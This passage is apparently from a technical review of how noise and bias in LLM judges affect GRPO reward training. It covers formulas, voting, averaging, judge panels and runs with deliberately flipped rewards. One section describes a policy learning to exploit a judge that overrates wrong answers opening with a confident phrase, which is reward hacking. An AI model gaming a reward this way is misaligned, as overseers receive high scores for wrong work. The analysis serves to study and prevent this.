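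El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the expected gradient of Dr. GRPO shrinks by exactly this factor. For GRPO the factor is

J × (standard deviation of the true rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the judge's rewards).

It also equals the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Unlike J, it depends on how often the policy is right. The table applies the formula to three invented judges, all with a J of 0.40.

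| Judge accepts | Policy right 10% of the time | Policy right 50% | Policy right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of right and 30% of wrong responses | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| All right and 60% of wrong responses | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 40% of right and no wrong responses | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On hard prompts, false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives do, because nearly every response is wrong and could be marked correct. The reverse holds on easy prompts, where nearly every response is correct and could be marked wrong.

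El Mansouri and colleagues undo the shrinkage on average by subtracting b from each reward and dividing by J, which requires knowing the error rates. The division also enlarges the noise, by a factor of 2.5 when J is 0.40. This correction has no effect in standard GRPO, which cancels any shift or rescaling of a group's rewards. Their GRPO version therefore also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of its value without the errors.

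### When a majority vote raises J

Take the judge that accepts 70% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones. If its calls are independent, the probability that at least two of three calls accept a right response is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

For a wrong response, the same calculation gives 0.216. A majority vote of three calls therefore raises J from 0.40 to 0.57.

But a judge with the same acceptance rates could instead give each response the same verdict on every call. It would always accept 70% of the right responses and always reject the other 30%, and it would be just as consistent about the wrong ones. All three calls would then agree, so J would stay at 0.40. Distinguishing these two judges requires repeated calls on each response, because a table of error rates from single calls would look the same for both.

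A majority vote can make the reward a weaker signal of correctness when the judge is lenient. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right responses and 80% of wrong ones, with independent calls. A majority of three accepts 99% and 90%, so J, the gap between the two rates, falls from 0.15 to 0.10. Using the fraction of the three calls that accept as the reward keeps the gap in expected reward at 0.15 and reduces the noise. For a policy that is right half the time, the reward's correlation with correctness is 0.23 for one call, 0.21 for the majority and 0.37 for the fraction. The fraction is also slightly better for the judge that accepts 70% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.57 for the majority.

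### Rate or fate

Rad and colleagues ask whether errors of this kind only slow learning down or change where it ends. They group the responses to a prompt into right and wrong ways of solving it and follow w, the probability that the policy picks a wrong one. In the simplest case, with GRPO and very small steps,

rate of change of w = −(learning rate) × J × w² × (1 − w)² ÷ (standard deviation of the judge's rewards).

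Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers become steadily rarer and accuracy approaches 100%.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, only random drift.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over and accuracy approaches 0%.

As long as J is positive, errors in the judge change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". The equation gives the speed relative to a perfect judge as the GRPO factor from the table of three judges. This factor changes as the policy improves, so their rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps is only approximate. The change may explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J in their runs with deliberately flipped rewards, since the policy started out right on only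 about 13% of problems.

Late in training the order reverses. With t as the number of steps, w eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the judge never rejects a right answer, and in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes about three times as many total steps with the first judge and ten times as many with the second. A judge that keeps rejecting right answers also keeps the standard deviation of the rewards high, so the few informative contrasts between right and wrong answers contribute less to the update.

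When w is 1, the rate of change is zero however good the judge is, because the policy never produces a right answer for the reward to reinforce.

### What can change the endpoint

Many reinforcement learning runs add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. The endpoint is then a balance between the penalty and the reward, and a weaker signal shifts that balance. El Mansouri and colleagues analyse an idealised GRPO that finds the best policy exactly in every round. The odds of a right answer after each round are

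starting model's odds × exp(J ÷ (β × standard deviation of the judge's rewards)),

where β is the weight of the penalty and the standard deviation comes from the round before. They prove that with the same β, a noisy judge always leads to a lower final accuracy than a perfect one. Rad and colleagues also find that a penalty stops the policy short of 100%.

How much the noise lowers final accuracy depends heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is right half the time and the judge accepts 70% of right and 30% of wrong responses. With a β of 1, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 69%, against nearly 100% with a perfect judge. With a β of 0.1, both accuracies are above 99.9%. In theory, then, the loss is serious only under a strong penalty, and some runs, including that of Chen and colleagues, omit the penalty.

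A more serious problem is the assumption that every wrong response to a prompt has the same chance of being accepted. Suppose the judge accepts 75% of right responses and 20% of ordinary wrong ones, but 95% of wrong ones that open with a certain confident phrase. If a fifth of the wrong responses use the phrase, the overall acceptance rate for wrong responses is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 95% = 35%, and J is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. The theory then predicts steady improvement, but responses with the phrase receive a higher average reward than right responses, so training makes them more common. Once all the wrong responses use the phrase, J is 0.75 − 0.95 = −0.20.

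Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training, and their equation still gives the direction of training at each moment. But a J measured before training can't guarantee the outcome when the policy can find responses that the judge overrates. Averaging more judge calls would make the judge's preference for those responses easier for the policy to learn.

### A judge with no noise and no signal

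Low noise in a judge's scores helps little if the scores barely differ between responses. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model then used to solve a problem. Half the reward depended on whether the solution passed a test. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning multiplied by how much the reasoning improved the second model's success rate.

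If every response in a group has the same quality score, ranking the responses by expected reward provably gives the same order as ranking them by success rate alone. The judge then adds no information about quality.

Their experiments came close to this case. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied the quality score, it gave the maximum to 573 of 600 logged samples, with a mean of 0.990. Such a judge would probably appear very consistent in a repeated-scoring test. Chen and colleagues' ratio guards against mistaking that consistency for a useful signal because it compares the noise with the spread between responses, and a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality differences has no spread in its expected scores.

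If 4.5% of scores fall below the maximum, independently of one another, about 31% of groups of eight contain at least one lower score. In a run that used only this judge's score as the reward, GRPO would give each response with a lower score a large negative advantage, whether or not the response was worse.

### When the judge's priorities shift

Some of the variation in scores comes from how a judge balances competing interests. Zheng and colleagues studied travel plans for groups whose members want different things. A single overall score requires the judge to estimate how satisfied each traveller would be and to decide how much each traveller counts. They model the deserved score as a weighted sum of satisfactions and split the variance of the judge's score into three parts:

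- errors in estimating each traveller's satisfaction
- changes in the weights
- a remainder for other variation in the score.

The weights always add up to 1, so a change in them matters only when the travellers are unequally satisfied. Suppose a plan gives one traveller a satisfaction of 0.9 and another 0.3. With equal weights it scores 0.60. If the judge shifts to weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to 0.66. Had both travellers been at 0.6, the shift would have changed nothing. For n travellers whose weights vary equally, the variance from this source is

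n² ÷ (n − 1) × (variance of each weight) × (variance of satisfaction across travellers).

Zheng and colleagues took 60 plans for two to eight travellers and made 55 versions of each, changing the presentation but keeping the content. Three judges scored every version at temperature 0 on a ten-point scale, and also scored each original five times. For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, the score variance was 1.10 across versions, compared with 0.42 across repeated scorings of the same original.

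Gemini 3 Flash gave identical scores on every repeat, but in one example its score went from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order in which the plan discussed three travellers changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for five orders of the same plan ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. Some of that range is ordinary noise, since DeepSeek's scores also varied between repeats, but for plans with three travellers that noise would typically spread five scores over at most about 2.5 points.

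Averaging repeated scores reduces only the variation between identical calls. Gemini's scores also depended on how the response presented its content, and every repeated call would reproduce that error. Two equally good plans in a GRPO group could then receive different rewards because they mention the travellers in a different order.

Shifting weights were a fairly small part of the problem. When Gemini output its weights explicitly, changes in them accounted for only 2% to 7% of the variance in its scores. With eight travellers, these changes moved a score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation across versions, and by 38% or more in the worst 5% of cases, which is enough to reverse the order of two close responses.

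This part is also easy to remove, because the weights can be fixed from the prompt before the judge sees any response. Using the same satisfaction estimates for eight travellers, Zheng and colleagues reduced the variance across versions from 0.96 with the judge's own weights to 0.72 with equal weights and 0.75 with fixed unequal ones. Some of the gain from equal weights comes from averaging the estimation errors more evenly. A rubric with preset weights and a separate verdict on each criterion has the same advantage over a single overall rating.

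## What averaging removes: tests on fixed responses

Researchers can test averaging without training a policy. They take a fixed set of responses with known labels, score each response with one verdict and then with several combined, and compare both scores with the labels. These tests also capture the judge's stable errors, which the signal-to-noise calculations leave out.

### Averaging several calls

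The simplest procedure is to send the same input to the judge several times and average the scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried this with up to eight calls on 1,753 queries from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each query with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge rated each response separately from 1 to 10, at temperature 1 and with its built-in reasoning switched off. A query counted as a success only if the correct response alone had the highest mean, so a tie for first counted as a failure.

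| Judge | 1 call per response | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

For all three judges, averaging three calls gave nearly 70% of the gain from averaging eight. The smaller judges, nano and mini, gained 19.1 and 14.4 points, compared with 9.8 for the full model. With eight calls, nano almost matched a single call to the full model. But averaging did not make the small judges equivalent to the large one. With eight calls each, mini and the full model picked the same winner on 78.7% of queries, and their agreement had almost stopped rising after five calls.

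The highest accuracy in the study, 85.8%, came from Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight calls and an extra sentence in the judge prompt about what to look for in that category of query. Lail and Markham describe this as 13.5 points above baseline, but the baseline is a single call to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 72.3%. Within one model, GPT-5.4, the same two changes raised accuracy by 11.9 points, from 71.7% to 83.6%. Averaging contributed 9.8 of those points and the extra sentence 2.1. Haiku reached 84.8% with eight calls and no extra sentence.

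The sentence left the typical noise in a response's score unchanged, at about 0.3 points, but made ties between the averaged scores rarer. This suggests that it widened the gaps between responses' scores, whereas averaging reduced the noise in them. Such a sentence can also lower accuracy. Sonnet's eight-call accuracy on mathematics fell from 89.0% to 75.3% when the judge was told to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer.

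### How much of the gain comes from ties

Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. With one call per response, 20.4% of GPT-5.4's queries ended in a tie, and with eight calls 4.5% did. The share of queries on which a wrong response won outright, calculated by subtracting the successes and ties from 100%, rose from about 8% to 14%, so averaging turned some ties into correct choices and others into wrong ones.

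Counting every tie as a failure therefore overstates the benefit of averaging. If each tie had been between the correct response and one other, and a coin flip had settled it, accuracy would have been 81.9% with one call and 83.8% with eight, a gain of about 2 points. Some ties probably involved more responses or left out the correct one, so a random pick would be correct less than half the time. The gain under random tie-breaking is therefore likely to be between 2 and 9.8 points. This matters for training because GRPO doesn't treat a tie as a failure, and a tie does less harm there than ranking responses in the wrong order.

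### Taking a majority vote

A majority vote returns the judge's most common verdict over several calls. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the majority of three runs was more accurate than the average single run. For the DeepSeek and Qwen judges, it was also more accurate than the best of the three runs.

Other judges gained almost nothing from voting. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research questions and write reports, includes a test of 11 judge configurations on 402 rubric criteria that people had labelled. Each configuration judged every criterion three times. Voting improved accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that the benchmark adopted, accuracy rose from 84.25% to 84.33%.

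Voting gained little because these judges rarely changed their verdicts. When three runs split two to one, voting raises accuracy on that criterion from two thirds to one if the majority is right, and lowers it from one third to zero if the majority is wrong. Voting can therefore add at most a third of a percentage point for every 1% of criteria on which the runs split. A judge that gives the same verdict three times on 98% of criteria can gain at most 0.7 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same verdict every time on 99.0% of criteria but was right on only 75.6%, so nearly all its errors recurred in every run.

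For numerical ratings, a majority vote also discards information. Suppose five calls rate one response 7, 7, 7, 9 and 9, and another 7, 7, 7, 5 and 5. The majority vote is 7 for both, but the means are 7.8 and 6.2. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares averaging with majority voting on scores that judges gave under several rewordings of the same instructions. On three datasets with human ratings, the average correlated with the human scores at 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54, compared with 0.47, 0.44 and 0.44 for the majority vote.

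A stricter rule accepts a score only if more than half of the prompt versions agree on it, and otherwise discards the item. It did better still, with correlations of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, though part of its advantage probably comes from skipping the hardest items. When the average filled in for the missing scores, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, better than plain averaging on one collection and slightly worse on the other two. A training run could drop responses with no majority score from their group, but the model would then learn nothing from them.

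### Reading the probabilities of the ratings

Some model providers let users read the probability that the judge assigned to each possible rating. If the judge outputs its rating directly, users can then compute its expected score from a single call. This score is the probability-weighted mean of the possible ratings, which Lee and colleagues used as a reward.

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely rating | Mean |
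|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Response B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6.5 |

In this invented example, the most likely rating is the same for both responses, although the judge's ratings skew higher for A and lower for B. Using the mean rating dates back at least to G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text with GPT-4, but its developers did not compare the mean with the most likely rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) made that comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using four judges and two benchmarks of paired responses. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

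When the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 9 without explanation, using the mean rating instead of the most likely one raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains come from choosing correctly between tied responses, not from counting ties as failures, since ties earned half credit. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better response in 72% of those. Compared with half credit, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, nearly all of GPT-4o's gain.

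When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale to 99 points, the share of ties rose slightly with GPT-4o's most likely rating, from 17% to 20%. The share fell from 16% to 3% with its mean rating rounded to a whole number.

The method loses much of its value when the judge writes an explanation first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating probabilities was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. For Llama, the mean's advantage over the most likely rating shrank from 7.1 points to 3.1. The probabilities reflect only the uncertainty that remains after one explanation. Once a judge has written that a proof has a gap in its third step, for example, it puts nearly all the probability on one rating, even though it might have missed the gap on another call.

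Repeated calls sample different explanations, so averaging their scores also averages over the variation between explanations. The two methods could be combined by computing the probability mean on each call and averaging the results, though Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this. They found that removing the explanation often improved accuracy. Their judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all asked for brief explanations, so the result may not hold for newer judges that reason at length.

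### Why temperature zero is not a substitute

Setting the temperature to 0 also gives a steadier score, but not the average one. A judge that outputs its rating directly returns the most likely rating, which would be 7 for both responses in the invented example. A judge that writes an explanation first returns the rating that follows one fixed explanation, which may be neither the mean nor the most common rating over many calls. Any difference between the returned rating and the mean is a stable error that further calls will repeat.

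In Lail and Markham's tests, GPT-5.4 with one call per response was about as accurate at temperature 0 (72.5%) as at temperature 1 (71.7%). Averaging eight calls raised accuracy to 77.1% at temperature 0 and 81.5% at temperature 1. Averaging identical scores would have changed nothing, so the gain at temperature 0 came from the variation that remains when random sampling is off. At temperature 1, the calls covered more of the judge's range of scores, and their mean separated the responses better.

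Raising the judge's temperature doesn't always make averaged scores more accurate. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a check in which a judge scored 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the five-call means correlated equally well with the correct order at all three temperatures, at about 0.88. However, the responses came from three widely spaced levels, so they were easier to tell apart than the similar responses in a GRPO group.

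### Varying the judge prompt

To reduce errors caused by the wording of the judge prompt, a team writes several versions of the instructions, scores every response under each and averages the scores. Every version must have the judge assess the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends keeping the rubric, the material, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same across versions. If the judge scored accuracy under one version and style under another, the average would mix the two.

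Changing the wording of a judge's instructions affects its verdicts by more than noise alone would explain. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each under two wordings of the same instruction, and compared how often a judge agreed with itself across the two wordings and on repeats of an identical prompt. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the study's threshold for practical importance. Yagubyan compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 calls per prompt. The majority verdicts under the two prompts favoured the same response on eight questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini.

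A variant that uses less compute draws one of the prompts at random for each call. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, include this in AgentTune, a software library for training AI agents, to keep a policy from adapting to one fixed judge prompt. They do not test its effect, and they intend the library's judge mainly for evaluation rather than for training rewards.

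Drawing a judge prompt at random for each call turns part of a prompt's stable error into noise. Suppose three prompts have errors of +0.6, 0 and −0.3 points on responses with a confident opening. A run that uses only the first prompt overrates these responses by 0.6 on every call. If each call draws one of the three at random, the average error is +0.1, with noise around it that has a standard deviation of 0.37. Single scores become less steady, but the noise can cancel over many updates, while the constant error of 0.6 would have accumulated. Drawing among these prompts cannot remove the average error of 0.1.

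If one judge prompt generally gives higher scores than another, drawing a prompt separately for each response in a GRPO group rewards some responses just for getting the lenient prompt. Drawing one prompt for the whole group avoids this, because subtracting the group's mean removes the leniency. The prompt still changes from group to group, so errors about particular features of responses can cancel over the run.

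### Combining different judges

Scores often vary more between judge models than across one judge's repeated scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation of one judge's repeated scores was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the quality measured. Across three judge models scoring the same answer, it was between 0.100 and 0.221. In GRPO, every judge on a panel should score every response in the group, because otherwise differences in leniency would distort the comparison, just as separately drawn prompts would.

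The benefit of a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Suppose there are m judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors contains m terms of σ² and m × (m − 1) terms of r × σ². Dividing by m² gives

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m.

The average of n independent judges would have an error variance of σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would be equally steady:

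effective votes = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ r and never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, the correlation between judges was about 0.44, so the nine counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99 votes. On the study's main task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39 and the panel counted as 2.18 votes.

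The next table applies the formula to measured correlations. The first two rows use the values Yang and colleagues found between repeated calls to the same judge.

| Judges or calls | Error correlation | 3 votes count as | 9 votes count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls to a Qwen3 judge | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Repeated calls to a MiniMax judge | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
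| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| Kohli's nine judges on RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.60 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| Ten judges built from small open models | 0.21 | 2.11 | 3.36 | 4.76 |

The third and fifth rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The ten judges in the last row were five models, each used with two prompt styles, one asking for a direct choice and the other for two ratings to compare. On RewardBench, errors were as strongly correlated between the two styles as within each style, so changing the style did not make the judges more independent.

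Models from different companies also shared many errors. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

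On the main task, Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items. Its members averaged 67.5%, and the best reached 71.8%. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A team that doesn't know which judge is best is therefore safer using a panel, but a team with enough labelled examples to find the best judge may do better using it alone. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly changed the results.

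A panel with more effective votes is not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, the panel had 3.8 effective votes and its majority was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs. A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had only 1.4 effective votes but was right on 93.3%. The formula for effective votes measures how steady the average is, and adding weaker judges can make the average steadier but less accurate.

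### From benchmark accuracy to ranking within a group

A judge can agree well with reference labels overall and still rank responses to the same prompt poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. The rest of the agreement came from recognising which prompts had generally better or worse responses, and GRPO discards that information when it subtracts the group's mean.

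Landesberg then used the scores to try to pick the best of the four responses. GPT-5's scores achieved 21.0% of the gain that always picking the best response would give over picking at random. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

RewardBench 2 is a much easier test of ranking. On 300 of its prompts, the same measure gave a gain of 86.7%, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.63. The improvements that Lail and Markham found there may therefore be larger than those in a GRPO group, where the responses are similar to one another.

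In a small test on 500 of the chatbot prompts, Landesberg replaced single judge scores with the mean of five. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy in picking the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

The within-prompt correlation can be used to estimate how much averaging over more calls would help. If the noise is unrelated to the labels, the correlation for a single score equals the correlation for the expected score times the square root of the signal share. With a signal share of 0.5, averaging over unlimited calls would raise a correlation of 0.27 to 0.27 ÷ 0.71, or 0.38, which is still below the 0.42 or so that Landesberg estimates is needed to capture half of the possible gain. For a noisier judge with a signal share of 0.23, the limit would be 0.56. Averaging therefore helps most when the low correlation comes from noise, which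 a team can check by scoring a sample of responses several times.

When GPT-5 had given two responses the same score but their labels differed, asking it directly which was better produced the right answer 78.5% of the time. For groups of four responses, however, comparisons did worse than separate scores. In a separate test on 40 prompts, comparing all six pairs in each group achieved 68.6% of the possible gain, while scoring the responses separately achieved 79.8%. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, comparisons achieved 12.3% and separate scores achieved 26.2%.

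The choice of judge made a larger difference. With single scores on a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4% of the possible gain and Llama 3.3 70B achieved 18.6%. The responses in these tests came from several models or system prompts. In a pilot closer to GRPO, one model wrote all four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. Twenty-four prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but the pilot shows that an overall correlation can be misleading for the comparisons GRPO makes.

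## Training runs with random errors added to the reward

Real judges make stable errors as well as noisy ones, so an ordinary training run can't isolate the harm done by noise. Four teams therefore trained models on mathematics or code, where a program can compute an exact reward, and reversed some of the rewards at random. They then scored the finished policy with the exact reward and compared it with a policy trained without added errors (the clean run). In one of the four studies alone, policies trained with added errors scored between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points below the clean run.

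The findings disagree partly because some teams reversed the rewards of all responses to a question together, while others made a separate random draw for each response.

### Reversing every reward for a question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four responses per problem. They reversed all four rewards for randomly selected problems. With 40% of problems reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 test peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals and about 5% before training. With 50% reversed, which makes the rewards uninformative, training collapsed.

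Another of their runs suggests that this test is not very sensitive to errors in the reward. They rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, such as "we know that", whether or not its answer was correct. Accuracy still reached 70.21%, then fell as the policy's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore added only about 5.6 points to the peak, and reversing the reward on 40% of the problems removed 3.8 of those points.

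Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used short Python problems with three tests each. The policy wrote a group of 16 responses to each problem, and each response's reward was the share of tests it passed. The table shows Qwen3 8B's scores on 90 held-out problems, averaged over three to six runs, when they reversed every test result for a whole group.

| Groups reversed | Score late in training | Change from clean run |
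|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | – |
| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 points |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 points |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 points |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 points |
| 50% | 35.5% | −53.5 points |

The estimates are imprecise. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the policy became less reliable, with its best single-attempt success rate falling from 81.4% in the clean run to 75.6%, but it still solved 89.4% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, the same as in the clean run.

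GRPO tolerates this kind of error well because reversing a whole group's rewards turns each reward r into 1 − r, which exactly flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its clean value, so the average update still has the right direction. In a group where every response is right, the reversal changes all the rewards from 1 to 0, so they are still tied and the advantages are still zero.

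Repetition probably helped too. With 48 problems per step and only 374 training problems, the policy had seen each problem about 33 times by the end of the table's runs. Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time, so a problem whose group was reversed on one pass usually had correct groups on later passes.

### Reversing single rewards

A judge scores each response in a separate call, and the sampling noise is independent between calls. Reversing rewards individually therefore imitates judge noise better. Lv and colleagues did not run this version. They argued that it would only make correct rewards sparser, which would slow the policy's progress but have little effect on its final performance.

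Plesner and colleagues did run it, along with two versions that reversed the results of individual tests. Each version used a 10% error rate, and the table gives the highest score during training.

| What each random draw reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All tests for all 16 responses | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test for all 16 responses | 89.3% | 89.1% |
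| All tests for one response | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| One test for one response | 85.4% | 87.5% |

For both models, separate errors lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while shared errors lowered it by at most 1.4. The versions with separate errors had only one or two runs each, so the order of the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

The gap between shared and separate errors probably comes from groups in which every response is right. These groups become common as the policy improves. If each response's reward has a 10% chance of being reversed, about 81% of these groups will contain at least one response marked wrong. When exactly one is marked wrong, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.75 and the other fifteen +0.25, although all sixteen are equally good. Reversing the results of individual tests produces unequal rewards in more than 99% of these groups.

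Rad and colleagues also reversed individual rewards in GRPO runs on about 10,000 Python problems. Without these reversals, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from about 13% to 20.8%. When the checker accepted 20% of wrong responses and rejected 10% of right ones, accuracy reached 18.6%. When it accepted half of each, accuracy ended at 13.4%, almost where it began. When it accepted 60% of wrong responses and 50% of right ones, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

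El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses, mostly with Dr. GRPO. The last two columns of the table give final accuracy at two levels of error.

| Policy | Test | Clean run | 10% of wrong accepted, 20% of right rejected | 30% of wrong accepted, 40% of right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
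| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The largest drop came at still higher error rates, with 40% of wrong responses accepted and 50% of right ones rejected. Llama-3.2-1B reached only 35.0%, 30.7 points below its clean run.

### Why the losses differ

Training length is one reason. If random errors only slow learning, as the theory predicts for any checker that is better than chance, a short run would show a loss in accuracy that a longer one might make up. In the runs of Rad and colleagues, accuracy was still rising when training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the runs don't show where it would have ended up.

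A KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point, can make the loss permanent. The other three teams left this penalty out, but El Mansouri and colleagues included it, which may contribute to the large losses in their table. It can't explain why Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points at the higher error level while Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2.

Model family doesn't explain the pattern well either. When Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 0, whereas Qwen-2.5-3B only learned more slowly with 40% reversed. They concluded that tolerance depends on how well a model can already reason. But when Plesner and colleagues trained the same Llama model on code with 5% to 20% of groups reversed, its best scores stayed close to the clean run's 65.8% (67.8% with 5% reversed and 64.3% with 20%). The two studies differ in task, algorithm and error rate,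 and Plesner and colleagues ran each noisy Llama setting only once. In the table from El Mansouri and colleagues, a Llama model is the least affected and a Qwen model the most.

The kind of error also matters. Rad and colleagues compared two checkers with the same Youden's J, which is the acceptance rate for right responses minus the rate for wrong ones. The first rejected 70% of right responses and accepted no wrong ones, and the policy reached 16.0%. The second accepted every right response and 70% of wrong ones, and the policy reached 14.6%. This fits the theory, in which a policy that is right 13% of the time gets a signal about 52% as strong as a perfect checker's from the first checker and 23% as strong from the second.

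Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their design couldn't separate the effects of the two errors. For each group, they used one random draw to decide whether to turn all passes into failures, and another to decide whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these changes happened, every reward in the group became identical and the advantages were zero, and if both happened, the advantages were reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome, so we can't use differences between the swapped runs to tell which error is worse.

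Clipping is another difference in principle. GRPO and its predecessor PPO stop rewarding changes to a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value when the policy wrote the response. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping barely affects the direction of learning when updates are small. El Mansouri and colleagues found in tests that it made updates more stable but did not undo the damage from the errors. Clipping matters more when the rewards contain no signal.

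### Wrong labels and spurious rewards

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the idea that this kind of training tolerates noise. They object that Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas a program that compares answers with a key makes the same mistake every time. In their own experiments, the errors were in the answer key.

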